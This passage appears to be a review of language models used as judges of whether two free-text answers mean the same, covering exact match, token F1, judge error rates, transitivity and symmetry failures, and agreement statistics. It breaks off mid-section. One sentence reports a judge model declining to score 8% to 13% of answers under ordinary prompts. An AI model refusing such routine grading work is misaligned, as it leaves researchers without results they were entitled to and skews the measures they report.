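# Language models as judges of whether two answers mean the same: contradictory verdicts and distorted measures of agreement

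## Free-text answers, reference answers and the measures built on them

A question-answering benchmark is a list of questions, each stored with an answer that the dataset treats as correct. Researchers put the questions to a language model and report the share it gets right. With multiple-choice questions, the model picks a letter and a short program checks it. But most questions that people ask come without options, and a model that answers freely may word the right answer differently from the stored one. Someone then has to decide whether the two answers mean the same. Paying people to do this is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second language model instead. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice as standard.

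A model's prediction is the free-text answer it gives. The reference answer is the answer, or list of answers, labeled correct in the dataset. An equivalence judge is a second model that decides whether two answers to a question mean the same.

### Why comparing strings fails

Suppose a model is asked "Who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*?" and replies "Eric Arthur Blair", while the reference answer is "George Orwell". The reply is correct because George Orwell was Blair's pen name. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on checking claims, uses the same fact in a worked example. The two traditional scoring methods still give the reply zero.

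*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to score a prediction against reference answers, exact match and token F1. Exact match puts the answers into lower case, strips punctuation and articles, and accepts a prediction only if the result is on the list of reference answers. Token F1 ignores word order and gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the prediction's words that occur in the reference answer, and recall, the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the prediction.

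| Prediction | Exact match with "George Orwell" | Token F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Orwell | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| Orwell | 0 | 0.67 | yes |
| Eric Arthur Blair | 0 | 0.00 | yes |
| George Eliot | 0 | 0.50 | no |

If the reference answer is "George Orwell", then "George Eliot", a different novelist, gets an F1 score of 0.5 because one of its two words matches. "Eric Arthur Blair", Orwell's real name, is correct but scores 0. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) found a similar mix of equivalent and non-equivalent answers across the non-zero scores, so F1 does not reliably measure how correct an answer is.

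Pen names are an extreme case, but ordinary ones are easy to find. Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, give the pair "nuclear weapon" and "atomic bomb". *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives "The early Polish state" and "Poland", a pair with an F1 of zero.

Exact match can greatly understate a system's accuracy, and by different amounts for different systems. Kamalloo and colleagues ran twelve systems on 301 questions from NQ-Open, a popular set of factual questions, and marked the answers by hand. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human marking. DPR, an older system that copies its answer out of a retrieved passage, rose only from 45.9% to 58.8%. The ranking changed too. A system called EMDR² came first under exact match with 53.2%, while a version of InstructGPT with 64 worked examples in its prompt scored 33.9%. Under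 human marking, that version of InstructGPT took the lead, with 75.8% to EMDR²'s 73.1%. More than half of the correct answers that exact match had rejected meant the same as the reference answer but were worded differently.

The problem persists with newer systems. Badshah and Sajjad tested DeepSeek-V3 on 300 questions from the same source. Its accuracy was 35.0% by exact match and 60.3% by the majority vote of three human markers, even though they used a lenient version of exact match that accepted any response containing a reference answer.

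One fix is to add more reference answers. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) added aliases from knowledge bases, and exact-match scores rose on all three datasets they tried. "Eric Arthur Blair" would then be accepted. Adding aliases helps much less with numbers and everyday phrases, which Kamalloo and colleagues point out are unlikely to be in a knowledge base.

Another fix is to turn both answers into numerical vectors with a neural network and accept pairs whose vectors are close. This tends to make the opposite error, accepting answers that differ in meaning. *PEDANTS* (2024) reports that such scores are high for pairs like "apple" and "pear" or "left" and "right", which appear in similar contexts but mean different things. On the DeepSeek-V3 answers, Badshah and Sajjad got 78.3% from BERTScore, a score of this type. That is 18 points above the human figure, whereas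 exact match was 25 points below it.

The choice of scorer can change what a study appears to find, including how much worse models do in Hindi than in English. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) scored the same responses to a multilingual exam by exact match and with a language-model judge. Average accuracy was 0.523 under exact match and 0.658 under the judge. The advantage of English questions over Hindi ones was 0.198 under exact match and 0.038 under the judge. Part of this difference is probably due to format, because the exam is multiple-choice and exact match checks only the option letter.

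### What the judge receives and returns

The prompt for an equivalence judge can be very short. The one that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, use contains a question and two responses. It asks whether the responses convey the same meaning, tells the judge to go by the responses alone and not by its own knowledge, and requires a yes or a no. That is the whole task. (The ban on outside knowledge matters more than it looks. A judge that truly obeyed it would have no way to connect Blair with Orwell, and how loosely to read "the same" is something on which reasonable people differ.)

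Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CorpusQA*, tell the judge not to solve the problem itself and to give an explanation before its final yes or no. They define accuracy as the percentage of predictions that the judge accepts. *Return or Revise?* (2026) gives the judge a list of accepted aliases and asks whether the prediction is equivalent to any of them. Its judge may also return "ambiguous" or "invalid", and both count as incorrect, which lowers the measured accuracy.

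A prompt like Yu and colleagues' does not require either answer to be a reference answer. They put the reference answer in the second slot to check whether a response is correct, or another response there to check whether two responses agree. Some studies have no reference answer. *Robusto-2* (2026), which compares people with vision-language models on questions about driving in Lima and New York, uses a judge to measure how much two respondents agree. The judge first decides whether the two answers are about the same thing, and only then whether they agree.

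### One question, three verdicts

Suppose now that two models answer the Orwell question:

- R, the reference answer: "George Orwell"
- A, the first model's prediction: "Eric Arthur Blair"
- B, the second model's prediction: "Orwell"

An equivalence judge can compare two models' answers, A and B, with the reference answer R and with each other. The reference verdicts, A against R and B against R, determine whether each answer is counted as correct. The pair verdict, A against B, determines whether the two models are counted as giving the same answer.

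Counting the judge's verdicts over a whole dataset gives estimates of two basic measures. A model's accuracy is the share of questions on which its prediction matches the reference answer. The disagreement rate, D, is the share on which the two models give different answers. Errors in the verdicts can distort both estimates.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine the disagreement rate, D. Suppose each model gets 70 questions out of 100 right. If both fail on the same 30 questions and give the same wrong answers, D is 0%. If they fail on the same 30 but always give different wrong answers, D is 30%. If they fail on different questions, D is 60%, because one model is right and the other is wrong on each of those 60 questions.

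When a question has a single reference answer, correct verdicts on whether each model's answer matches it are usually enough to determine whether the two answers match each other. If answers A and B both match the reference R, they match each other, and if only one matches R, they differ. A pair verdict, which compares A and B directly, is needed only when both are wrong. For example, if R is "George Orwell", two replies of "Aldous Huxley" agree and replies of "Aldous Huxley" and "H. G. Wells" don't, but comparing each reply with R gives the same result in both cases. A researcher who collects pair verdicts on every question therefore has two ways to determine agreement on many of them, and with an imperfect judge the two results can contradict each other.

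The number of verdicts also grows quickly, because n predictions need n reference verdicts and n(n − 1)/2 pair verdicts. Two predictions need three verdicts. Yu and colleagues draw 16 answers to each question from a single model, so they need 16 + 120 = 136 verdicts per question.

### Two kinds of judge error

A judge can reject two answers that mean the same or accept two that don't. A single error rate would combine these two errors, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two numbers. Sensitivity, s, is the chance that the judge labels two answers "same" when they mean the same. Specificity, c, is the chance that it labels them "different" when they differ in meaning.

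To estimate them, researchers need pairs that people have already labelled. Here are invented counts for 200 such pairs:

| | Judge: "same" | Judge: "different" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: same | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| People: different | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

Each number comes from one row. Sensitivity is 108/120 = 0.90, and specificity is 76/80 = 0.95.

A researcher without human labels would have only the bottom row of the table. If each pair consists of a prediction and a reference answer, the true accuracy is 120/200 = 60%, and the judge's verdicts give 112/200 = 56%. If each pair consists of two models' predictions, the true disagreement rate is 80/200 = 40%, and the verdicts give 88/200 = 44%. The judge got 16 pairs wrong, but the count of "same" verdicts is off by only 8 because the 4 false acceptances cancel 4 of the 12 false rejections. A measured rate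 can therefore be close to the true rate even when a fair number of the verdicts are wrong.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* considers the reverse case, a judge that accepts everything. Its sensitivity is 1, its specificity is 0, and it scores every model at 100% regardless of the model's true accuracy. Real judges fall somewhere in between, depending on the judge, the dataset and the model that wrote the answers.

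### The rules that sameness obeys

Whatever standard of sameness people settle on, they usually expect it to behave like what mathematicians call an equivalence relation. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) states the three rules compactly. In terms of answers:

- Reflexive: every answer is the same as itself.
- Symmetric: if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A.
- Transitive: if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C.

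Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use this definition to make meanings countable. A relation that obeys all three rules divides any collection of answers into non-overlapping groups, each with one meaning. For example, "George Orwell", "Eric Arthur Blair" and "Orwell" form one group, and "George Eliot" forms another.

A judge that compares answers one pair at a time can return verdicts that contradict each other. Each verdict comes from a separate call to the model, and the prompt contains one question and two answers, with no record of the other verdicts. So the judge may match "Eric Arthur Blair" with "George Orwell", match "Orwell" with "George Orwell", and then return "different" for "Eric Arthur Blair" against "Orwell". No grouping of the three answers fits all three verdicts. The last verdict may arise because the two strings share no words and the prompt doesn't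 include the full pen name that would link them.

Researchers differ in how much consistency they assume between verdicts. Kuhn and colleagues, who used a smaller classifier instead of a prompted language model, assumed transitivity so that they could compare each new answer with just one member of each existing group. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), which does prompt a language model to judge similarity, does not assume transitivity and compares every answer with every other. Yu and colleagues warn that pair verdicts "need not be transitive", but they do assume symmetry, so they judge each pair in one order and use the verdict for both. This halves the number of judgments, but it cannot detect verdicts that would change with the order.

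### Sameness is not preference

Badshah and Sajjad note that research on language models as judges has concentrated on asking a model which of two responses is better, or how good a single response is on some criterion such as relevance. Neither task is the same as judging whether two answers are equivalent, but the first, preference judging, looks similar because the model also receives one question and two answers and returns a one-word verdict.

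Preference verdicts and equivalence verdicts mean different things. Given "Orwell" and "George Orwell, the English novelist who also wrote *Animal Farm*", a preference judge might reasonably pick the fuller reply, while an equivalence judge should return "same". If two models both answer "Aldous Huxley", an equivalence judge should again return "same", even though both are wrong.

Preference and equivalence judging also differ in their logic, which limits how far findings about one carry over to the other. Swapping the two answers should reverse a preference verdict from "first" to "second", but it should leave an equivalence verdict unchanged. Badshah and Sajjad report that language-model judges are known to favour answers by their position. This bias affects which answer wins in preference judging, but in equivalence judging any effect of order appears as a verdict that changes between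 "same" and "different", so researchers have to measure it separately. Inconsistent preferences can also form a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, whereas inconsistent equivalence verdicts on three answers always consist of two "same" and one "different".

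## What counts as the same answer

Nobody can say that a judge got a verdict wrong without first settling what "same" means, and researchers have settled it in several ways. Five kinds of prediction bring out the differences:

| Kind of prediction | Question | Reference answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More specific | When did people first land on the Moon? | July 1969 | 20 July 1969 |
| Added true detail | Who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*? | George Orwell | George Orwell, who also wrote *Animal Farm* |
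| Alias | Who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*? | George Orwell | Eric Arthur Blair |
| Rounded number | How high is Mount Everest? | 8,849 m | 8,800 m |
| Hedged | Who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*? | George Orwell | George Orwell, or possibly Aldous Huxley |

### Mutual entailment

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A short answer becomes a statement when read with its question, so "July 1969" stands for "People first landed on the Moon in July 1969". Under mutual entailment, two answers count as the same if each entails the other.

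This standard is strict. "20 July 1969" entails "July 1969", but "July 1969" doesn't give the day, so the two count as different. The *Animal Farm* answer differs from plain "George Orwell" for the same reason. The hedged answer fails because it doesn't entail that Orwell wrote the book. The heights 8,849 m and 8,800 m contradict each other if both are read as exact. Only the alias can pass, and only if the judge may use outside knowledge.

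The advantage of this strict standard is that it defines a relation that obeys all three rules of sameness by construction. If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, and the same reasoning holds in reverse, from C to A. A judge that applied the standard perfectly would never contradict itself, but real judges make mistakes and do contradict themselves.

Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, argue that requiring two answers to entail each other is too strict for free text. They ran three pairs of answers that a person would probably call the same through DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model set up to recognise entailment, and it rejected all three. But the rejections don't all have the same cause. In one pair, both answers describe mammals as warm-blooded and hairy, and one adds "like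 humans and dogs". The other answer doesn't entail that addition, so the classifier applied the standard correctly, and the standard itself seems too strict. In another pair, one answer says that heated ice boils after it becomes water, and the other says that it melts into water before it boils. These entail each other on any ordinary reading, so that rejection looks like a plain mistake by the classifier. Three chosen pairs are too few to show how common either problem is.

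Grewal and colleagues prefer a similarity score between numerical vectors, and the three pairs scored between 0.89 and 0.97. But a high score of this type doesn't guarantee the same meaning, as the pair "left" and "right" showed.

### The same fact in answer to this question

A looser standard counts two answers as the same if they supply the same requested information, and ignores anything else they contain. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) instruct their judge to check whether the answers give the same core fact, entity or value, however it is phrased, and to treat pen names and other aliases as equivalent.

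"Eric Arthur Blair" now passes, and so does the answer that mentions *Animal Farm*. The hedged answer fails because it doesn't settle on an author. For the Moon landing and Mount Everest, the verdict depends on how much precision the question calls for. "July 1969" and "20 July 1969" are the same answer to "In which year did people first land on the Moon?" but different answers to "On which day?" If the question is only "When?", it's unclear whether they count as the same.

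*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, by Jannis Bulian and colleagues at Google, gives good examples of this dependence. They worked with SQuAD, a dataset in which each question comes with a Wikipedia passage. "Secondary school" means the same as "secondary school teachers" if the question is which types of teachers are retiring. "Queen Bees" means the same as "women" only to someone who has read the passage, where Nikola Tesla uses the phrase as a metaphor. "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are the same answer to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022.

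Such cases seem to be a minority, at least among SQuAD's short answers. Bulian and colleagues trained a small classifier, BEM, to predict human verdicts. It matched them 89.3% of the time when given only the two answers and 90.7% when also given the question. Adding the passage lowered accuracy to 89.5%, and when the researchers checked 100 examples themselves, only 2 or 3 needed a close look at the passage.

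Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, replace the entailment classifier with a language-model judge. They treat "Concave lens" and "Concave" as the same answer, although the bare phrases would fail a test of mutual entailment. Two people reviewed a sample of the judge's groupings and approved 97.5% and 96.5% of them, and a second language model, GPT-5.5, approved 90.5%. Getting reviewers to approve a grouping is an easier test for the judge than matching groupings they made independently, because more than one grouping can look reasonable.

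This standard is transitive if the question fixes the kind of value each answer must give, such as a year or a person. The judge then reduces every answer to its value and compares the values, and two values that both equal a third must equal each other. If the question leaves the precision open, the judge may compare one pair of answers by year and another by day, so transitivity is no longer guaranteed.

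### At least as good as the reference

Bulian and colleagues drop symmetry on purpose. Under their definition, a prediction can stand in for the reference answer if it meets two conditions:

1. It contains at least the relevant information in the reference answer, and possibly more.
2. It adds nothing misleading and no excessive, superfluous material.

Relevance depends on the question and the passage. A prediction may also omit irrelevant or misleading information found in the reference answer and still get full credit.

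So the answer "20 July 1969" passes when the reference is "July 1969", but the reverse fails because the answer leaves out the day. The alias passes. The *Animal Farm* detail probably passes too, unless someone finds it excessive. "8,800 m" fails if the lost 49 metres matter to the person asking. The hedged answer fails because mentioning Huxley is misleading, but an answer containing "or" can pass. When the question was which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency and the reference was "HIV/AIDS", raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", in which the extra option was also true.

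The researchers needed plausible predictions for people to judge. They split SQuAD's training questions into five parts and trained five models, each on four of the parts, so that every model could answer questions it hadn't seen. For the development questions, they used three existing systems, BiDAF, XLNet and Luke. They discarded every prediction that exactly matched a reference answer and paired the rest with the question's references (up to six for a development question). This gave 17,655 pairs, on which raters made 23,260 judgements.

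Each rater saw the question, the passage and the two answers, and began by saying whether the second answer was completely different. If it was, the rating stopped there. If not, the rater said whether the second answer would tell someone asking the question at least as much, without losing anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. A "yes" counted as equivalent. A "no" led to two more questions, on whether the answer removed important information and whether it added bad information. The researchers had started with a much shorter question, whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, and found that it often confused people. They also kept the word "equivalence" out of the task because raters might interpret it differently. (Many prompts for language-model judges depend on exactly that word, or on "same meaning".)

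With the longer wording, human raters were unanimous on more than 88% of the pairs that several of them judged. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84.

The raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent, though none matched exactly. Counting those answers as correct raised BiDAF's accuracy on the development questions from 71.6% to 83.3%, and Luke's from 89.8% to 96.8%. Average token F1 was between the two accuracy figures for each model, at 80.8% for BiDAF and 95.0% for Luke.

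As with the Orwell answers, word overlap gave high scores to some answers that differed in meaning and low scores to some that matched. "P is not equal to NP" scored 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim. "June" scored 0.66 against "every June", but raters rejected it. "0.5–1.4 m" scored 0 against "50–140 cm", which is the same range. Scores also depended on the number of reference answers. BiDAF's average F1 was 73.3% with one reference per question and 80.8% with all of them.

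Elsewhere, the paper describes almost all answers with non-zero scores as equivalent, which conflicts with its description of them as a mix of equivalent and non-equivalent answers. The threshold results suggest that "almost all" is closer to the truth. Counting pairs with F1 above 0.5 as the same agreed with the raters on about 76% of pairs, and lowering the threshold to about 0.2 raised this to between 82% and 85%. Lowering it reclassified only the pairs scoring between the two thresholds, so the raters must have judged most of those equivalent.

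Some evidence suggests that direction matters in practice. When the researchers made BEM symmetric, its accuracy dropped from 89.4% to 87.0% on one set of pairs and from 89.7% to 84.6% on another. But BEM had learned from one-directional ratings, so some loss was to be expected.

The asymmetric standard works well for comparing an answer with a reference, but badly for comparing two models' predictions with each other. Neither prediction is the reference, and each can improve on the reference in a different way. For example, "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" and "HIV/AIDS, or severe malnutrition" could both pass against the reference "HIV/AIDS", but they would fail against each other because each lacks something the other contains.

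### Tolerance rules

Numbers rarely match exactly, so some researchers accept any number close enough to the reference. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, compared models' direct answers with the answers they reached by working through sub-questions. Their judge accepts two numbers a and b when

|a − b| ≤ max(0.5, 5% of the reference).

Calendar dates and years must match exactly. One prediction in the study counted as wrong because it was a day off the reference date of 30 March 1971.

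Under these rules "8,800 m" passes, since it differs from 8,849 by only 49 and the 5% tolerance allows about 442. Aliases pass, and so does extra detail that doesn't contradict the reference. A contradiction in any part of the prediction makes it wrong, which probably rules out the hedged answer. The rules conflict on "20 July 1969" when the reference is "July 1969", because they permit extra detail but require dates to match exactly.

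The minimum margin of 0.5 has odd effects on small numbers. If the reference is a probability of 0.3, a prediction of 0.7 passes. But whole numbers must match exactly until the reference reaches 20, because 5% of anything smaller is less than 1.

The larger problem is that a tolerance rule breaks the rules of sameness even when the judge does all the arithmetic correctly:

| Prediction | Reference | Difference | 5% of reference | Verdict |
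|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 4 | 5.2 | same |
| 104 | 108.5 | 4.5 | 5.425 | same |
| 100 | 108.5 | 8.5 | 5.425 | different |
| 100 | 105.2 | 5.2 | 5.26 | same |
| 105.2 | 100 | 5.2 | 5 | different |

Transitivity fails in the top three rows, where 100 matches 104 and 104 matches 108.5, but 100 doesn't match 108.5. Swapping prediction and reference in those rows changes none of the verdicts. Symmetry fails in the bottom two rows, where 100 passes against a reference of 105.2, but 105.2 fails against a reference of 100. The margin is a percentage of the reference, so a larger reference gets a wider margin.

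The same thing can happen around a single reference answer. With a 5% tolerance and a reference of 100, predictions of 96 and 104 are both correct. But they differ by 8, which is more than 5% of either, so the correct verdict on the pair is "different". Two models can therefore both be right and still count as disagreeing, even when the judge makes no mistake.

Symmetry is easy to restore. If the margin is 5% of the larger number, or a fixed amount such as 5 units, the order of the answers doesn't matter. Transitivity is harder because small steps add up, and fifteen steps of 5% more than double a number. Rounding restores transitivity because it reduces each answer to a single value, but rounding to the nearest ten makes 104 and 106 different and 96 and 104 the same. On a continuous scale, no transitive rule can accept every pair within some margin and also reject pairs that are far apart.

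Madhwal and colleagues use a second prompt to judge whether two answers match. It keeps the phrase "5% of reference" although neither answer is a reference, so the judge has to pick one. For 100 and 105.2, the verdict depends on that choice, because the difference is more than 5% of 100 but less than 5% of 105.2.

### Judge prompts that set different standards

Published prompts mostly mix these standards. They also leave gaps, which the judge fills in its own way:

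| Prompt | Different specificity | Extra true detail | Alias | Close numbers | Several options in one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madhwal and colleagues, reference verdict | no general rule; dates exact | same | same | same within margin | no rule |
| Madhwal and colleagues, pair verdict | no general rule; dates exact | same | same | same within margin | same if one option in the second answer matches |
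| Tang and colleagues, grouping | different | no rule | no rule | different | no rule |
| Tang and colleagues, pair verdict | no rule | no rule | same | no rule | no rule |

Tang and colleagues use two standards in one study. Their grouping prompt separates answers that differ in date, number or specificity, so "July 1969" and "20 July 1969" go into different groups. Their pair prompt doesn't mention specificity, so a judge could reasonably match those two answers. Under the pair prompt, the judge must also return "false" whenever equivalence is unclear, which should make false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common.

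The pair prompt from Madhwal and colleagues effectively accepts one-way entailment. When the question doesn't ask for a specific number of items, two answers match if one is a subset of the other. If the question is which instruments a musician played, "piano" matches "piano; violin", and "piano; violin" matches "violin", but "piano" doesn't match "violin", so transitivity fails for non-numerical answers too.

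Their rule on alternatives is riskier. If the second answer contains options separated by semicolons, the judge compares the first answer with each option and accepts any match. But the researchers also tell the answering models to separate list items with semicolons. A judge that followed the rule literally would treat "France" as the same answer as "France; Italy" even if the question asked for both countries, and might reject the same two answers in the opposite order. The subset rule and the alternatives rule can only add "same" verdicts, so they raise measured agreement, by an amount that depends on how many questions have lists for answers.

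Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, studied whether mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion changes how well models answer medical exam questions. For the free-text part, they had GPT-5-mini group the answers by clinical meaning and then judge them. It accepts "third-generation cephalosporin", a class of antibiotics, when the reference answer is "ceftriaxone", one drug in that class. By contrast, the asymmetric standard of Bulian and colleagues rejects a prediction that drops relevant information. GPT-5-mini also accepts a prediction that names the reference drug alongside other acceptable options, joined by "and" or "or".

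Testoni and Calixto prompt a model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs or drug classes. Ceftriaxone and cefotaxime meet both conditions because they are different drugs in the same class. Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that several groupings can be valid, depending on the level of abstraction. The choice of grouping can affect accuracy, because they judge one randomly chosen answer from each group and apply its verdict to the whole group. If a group includes one drug that the judge would accept and another that it would reject, the score for all its answers depends on which answer is chosen.

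To check the judge, an intensive-care clinician labelled 82 responses and agreed with it on 89% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.78. Because the clinician and the judge used the same written guidelines, this high agreement is good evidence that the judge applies them much as a doctor would, but it does little to settle whether naming the class should count as naming the drug.

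### Acceptable answers and equivalent answers

Some questions have more than one right answer, and those answers differ under any standard of sameness. Tang and colleagues give the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Both are acceptable, meaning that each correctly answers the question as asked, but they aren't equivalent because they name different people. Similarly, botanists classify a red bell pepper as a fruit, while cooks treat it as a vegetable.

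A list of reference answers may contain several names for one person or the names of several people. A judge that only checks whether a prediction matches something on the list returns "same" in either case, so two predictions can both be marked correct without agreeing with each other.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions correctly. Of these questions, 10 have two right answers, and on 6 of those 10 the models choose different ones. Both models have an accuracy of 100%, and their disagreement rate D is 6%. A researcher who assumed that two correct answers always agree would report a D of 0%.

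One solution is to rewrite the question so that it has exactly one right answer. Tang and colleagues call the rewritten question a clarification if its answer is also a right answer to the original. "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?" is a clarification. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" also has one answer, but it doesn't qualify because the original question is about the snake. Two clarifications are equivalent if they lead to the same answer. If every right answer has at least one clarification, the right answers correspond one to one with the groups of equivalent clarifications. Once a question names the film, any two acceptable answers to it are equivalent.

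Somebody still has to decide how many right answers the original question has, and existing labels aren't always reliable. When Tang and colleagues built a set of 100 ambiguous questions, 96 of them from an older dataset called AmbigQA, they had to discard questions that had extra answers only because the question had been changed. "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" had a second answer because someone had rewritten it to ask about the first woman. They also merged duplicates. For "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?", AmbigQA had six rewritten questions but only two answers, Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced it, and Bonnie Tyler, who originally recorded it. If one model answers "Steinman" and another answers "Tyler", both should be marked correct, but the verdict when comparing their answers should still be "different".

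## Judging a prediction against a reference answer

Researchers mostly test whether two answers mean the same in order to grade predictions against reference answers. Recent language-model judges do this about as well as people when each question has one right answer and the dataset contains it. When the reference list is out of date or leaves out valid answers, these judges reject many correct predictions but accept few wrong ones.

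### From response to verdict

Marking a response takes four steps: extracting the answer, writing the prompt, choosing the labels and reading the verdict.

Extracting the final answer matters because a model that reasons at length may propose and reject several candidates before settling on one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, let models reason freely, asked them to put the final answer inside tags, and graded only the tagged text.

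The judge then receives the question q, the reference answer r and the extracted answer c, and returns a verdict v. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), a paper on judges that go wrong because of their own knowledge, writes this as v = LLM(q, r, c). An ideal judge goes by r, so it will mark a right answer as incorrect if r is wrong.

The prompt also has to state what counts as a match. Chandak and colleagues use a one-directional standard much like that of Bulian and colleagues, so "Labrador" passes when the reference is "dog", but not the other way round. Two numbers match if they differ by less than 1% of their mean, whichever is the reference. Chandak and colleagues also tell the judge to check only whether the answers match, not whether the response is correct.

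Finally, a program reads the verdict. In Chandak and colleagues' set-up, the judge may think step by step but has to end with a 0 or a 1 inside tags. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, ask for a single character and no explanation. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, ask for a short structured record. They count a score as missing if the program can't read the output or the judge states that it can't decide. GPT-6.1 Terra declined to score 8% to 13% of answers under the paper's ordinary judge prompts. A researcher who drops those answers instead of counting them as incorrect is measuring accuracy on a different set of questions.

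The same judge may also return different verdicts on the same answer. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a test of assistants on questions about the EU AI Act, ran its judge three times per answer. A human reviewer agreed with the sampled verdict in all 50 cases checked. In two of those cases the judge's repeated verdicts conflicted, and agreement would have been 48 out of 50 if the "fail" had been sampled in both.

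### Labels beyond correct and incorrect

Two labels are enough for computing accuracy, but they treat a near miss, a refusal and a plain error alike. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) adds a third label, "not attempted", and illustrates its prompt with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The reference answer is "Malia and Sasha". Here is how four predictions would come out under three schemes:

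| Prediction | Two labels | With "not attempted" | With "partial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasha and Malia Obama | correct | correct | full credit |
| Malia | incorrect | incorrect | partial |
| Malia, Sasha, and Susan | incorrect | incorrect | partial or none |
| I don't know | incorrect | not attempted | none |

The "not attempted" label is useful because admitting ignorance does less harm than inventing a name, but refusals aren't always easy to recognise. A person who checked the judge's decisions on whether a response had declined to answer agreed with 84% of them. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labelled the response a refusal and the person did not.

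Partial credit is harder to judge. *AuthTrace* (2026), which tests question answering over the collected writings of single authors, scores answers from 0 to 3, and most disagreement between judge and annotator was over whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2. The judge and annotator agreed on 82% of answers when answers counted only as correct or incorrect. Feng and colleagues ran four graders twice on the same answers and found that "cannot judge" and in-between labels such as "partial" were the least repeatable outputs. Between 79% and 89% of the answers labeled "cannot judge" were correct, so a researcher who counts that label as a failure will mostly penalize correct answers.

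*Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a measure that combines ratings from two prompts, which present the reference and the response in different orders. Each rating is 0 for no alignment, 2 for partial or 4 for exact, and the score is the average of the two ratings divided by 4. Averaging reduces the effect of order but can hide disagreement between the ratings, since a score of 0.5 can come from two ratings of "partial" or from one "exact" and one "none".

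Graders need a separate rule for hedged answers. Feng and colleagues' grader, FactForm, first records whether the prediction commits to one answer. An answer that expresses doubt and then names someone counts as committed, so "I'm not sure, but George Orwell" gets the same mark as "George Orwell". A prediction that offers two candidates without choosing scores 0.25, whatever the candidates are. That may be too harsh, because annotators judged about 69% of such answers correct, although the sample was small.

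For committed answers, the grader then records how the prediction relates to the reference list:

- equivalent, or more specific and consistent with a reference (both count as a match);
- coarser, meaning right as far as it goes but less precise than any reference;
- partial, meaning some of several requested items;
- different.

This separates cases that a two-way label merges. If the question asks for an exact date, "1969" is coarser than "20 July 1969", while "1971" is different.

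### Scott's pi

The simplest check on a judge is the share of verdicts on which it agrees with people. This share can be misleading. If a model gets 70% of its answers right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore use Scott's pi, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)².

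Pₒ is the observed agreement, and m is the average of the share of answers that people mark correct and the share that the judge marks correct. Pₑ is the chance that two graders agree if each marks answers correct at random at the rate m. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

Of the 200 invented pairs from the first section, people called 120 "same" and the judge called 112 "same". They gave the same verdict on 184 pairs.

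- Pₒ = 184/200 = 0.92
- m = (0.60 + 0.56)/2 = 0.58
- Pₑ = 0.58² + 0.42² = 0.513
- π = (0.92 − 0.513)/(1 − 0.513) = 0.84

For the judge that accepts everything, m is 0.85, Pₑ is 0.745 and π is −0.18. Cohen's kappa, which computes chance agreement from each grader's own rate, would be 0. Chandak and colleagues prefer π because, at fixed agreement, kappa rises as the judge's rate moves away from the human's.

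Pi is almost unaffected by the direction of a judge's errors. The judge in the example made 12 false rejections and 4 false acceptances, which gave a pi of 0.84 and a measured accuracy of 56%, against a true accuracy of 60%. If it had made 4 false rejections and 12 false acceptances, pi would be 0.83 and the measured accuracy would be 64%.

### With and without a reference answer

Chandak and colleagues wanted to know whether free-text marking could replace multiple choice, which has the known weakness that the options can give away the answer. They trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark on which chance is about 10%.

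They began with the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, because a rule-based program can check the final expressions. The answers came from Qwen2.5-7B. They then compared several ways of marking it with the program's verdicts:

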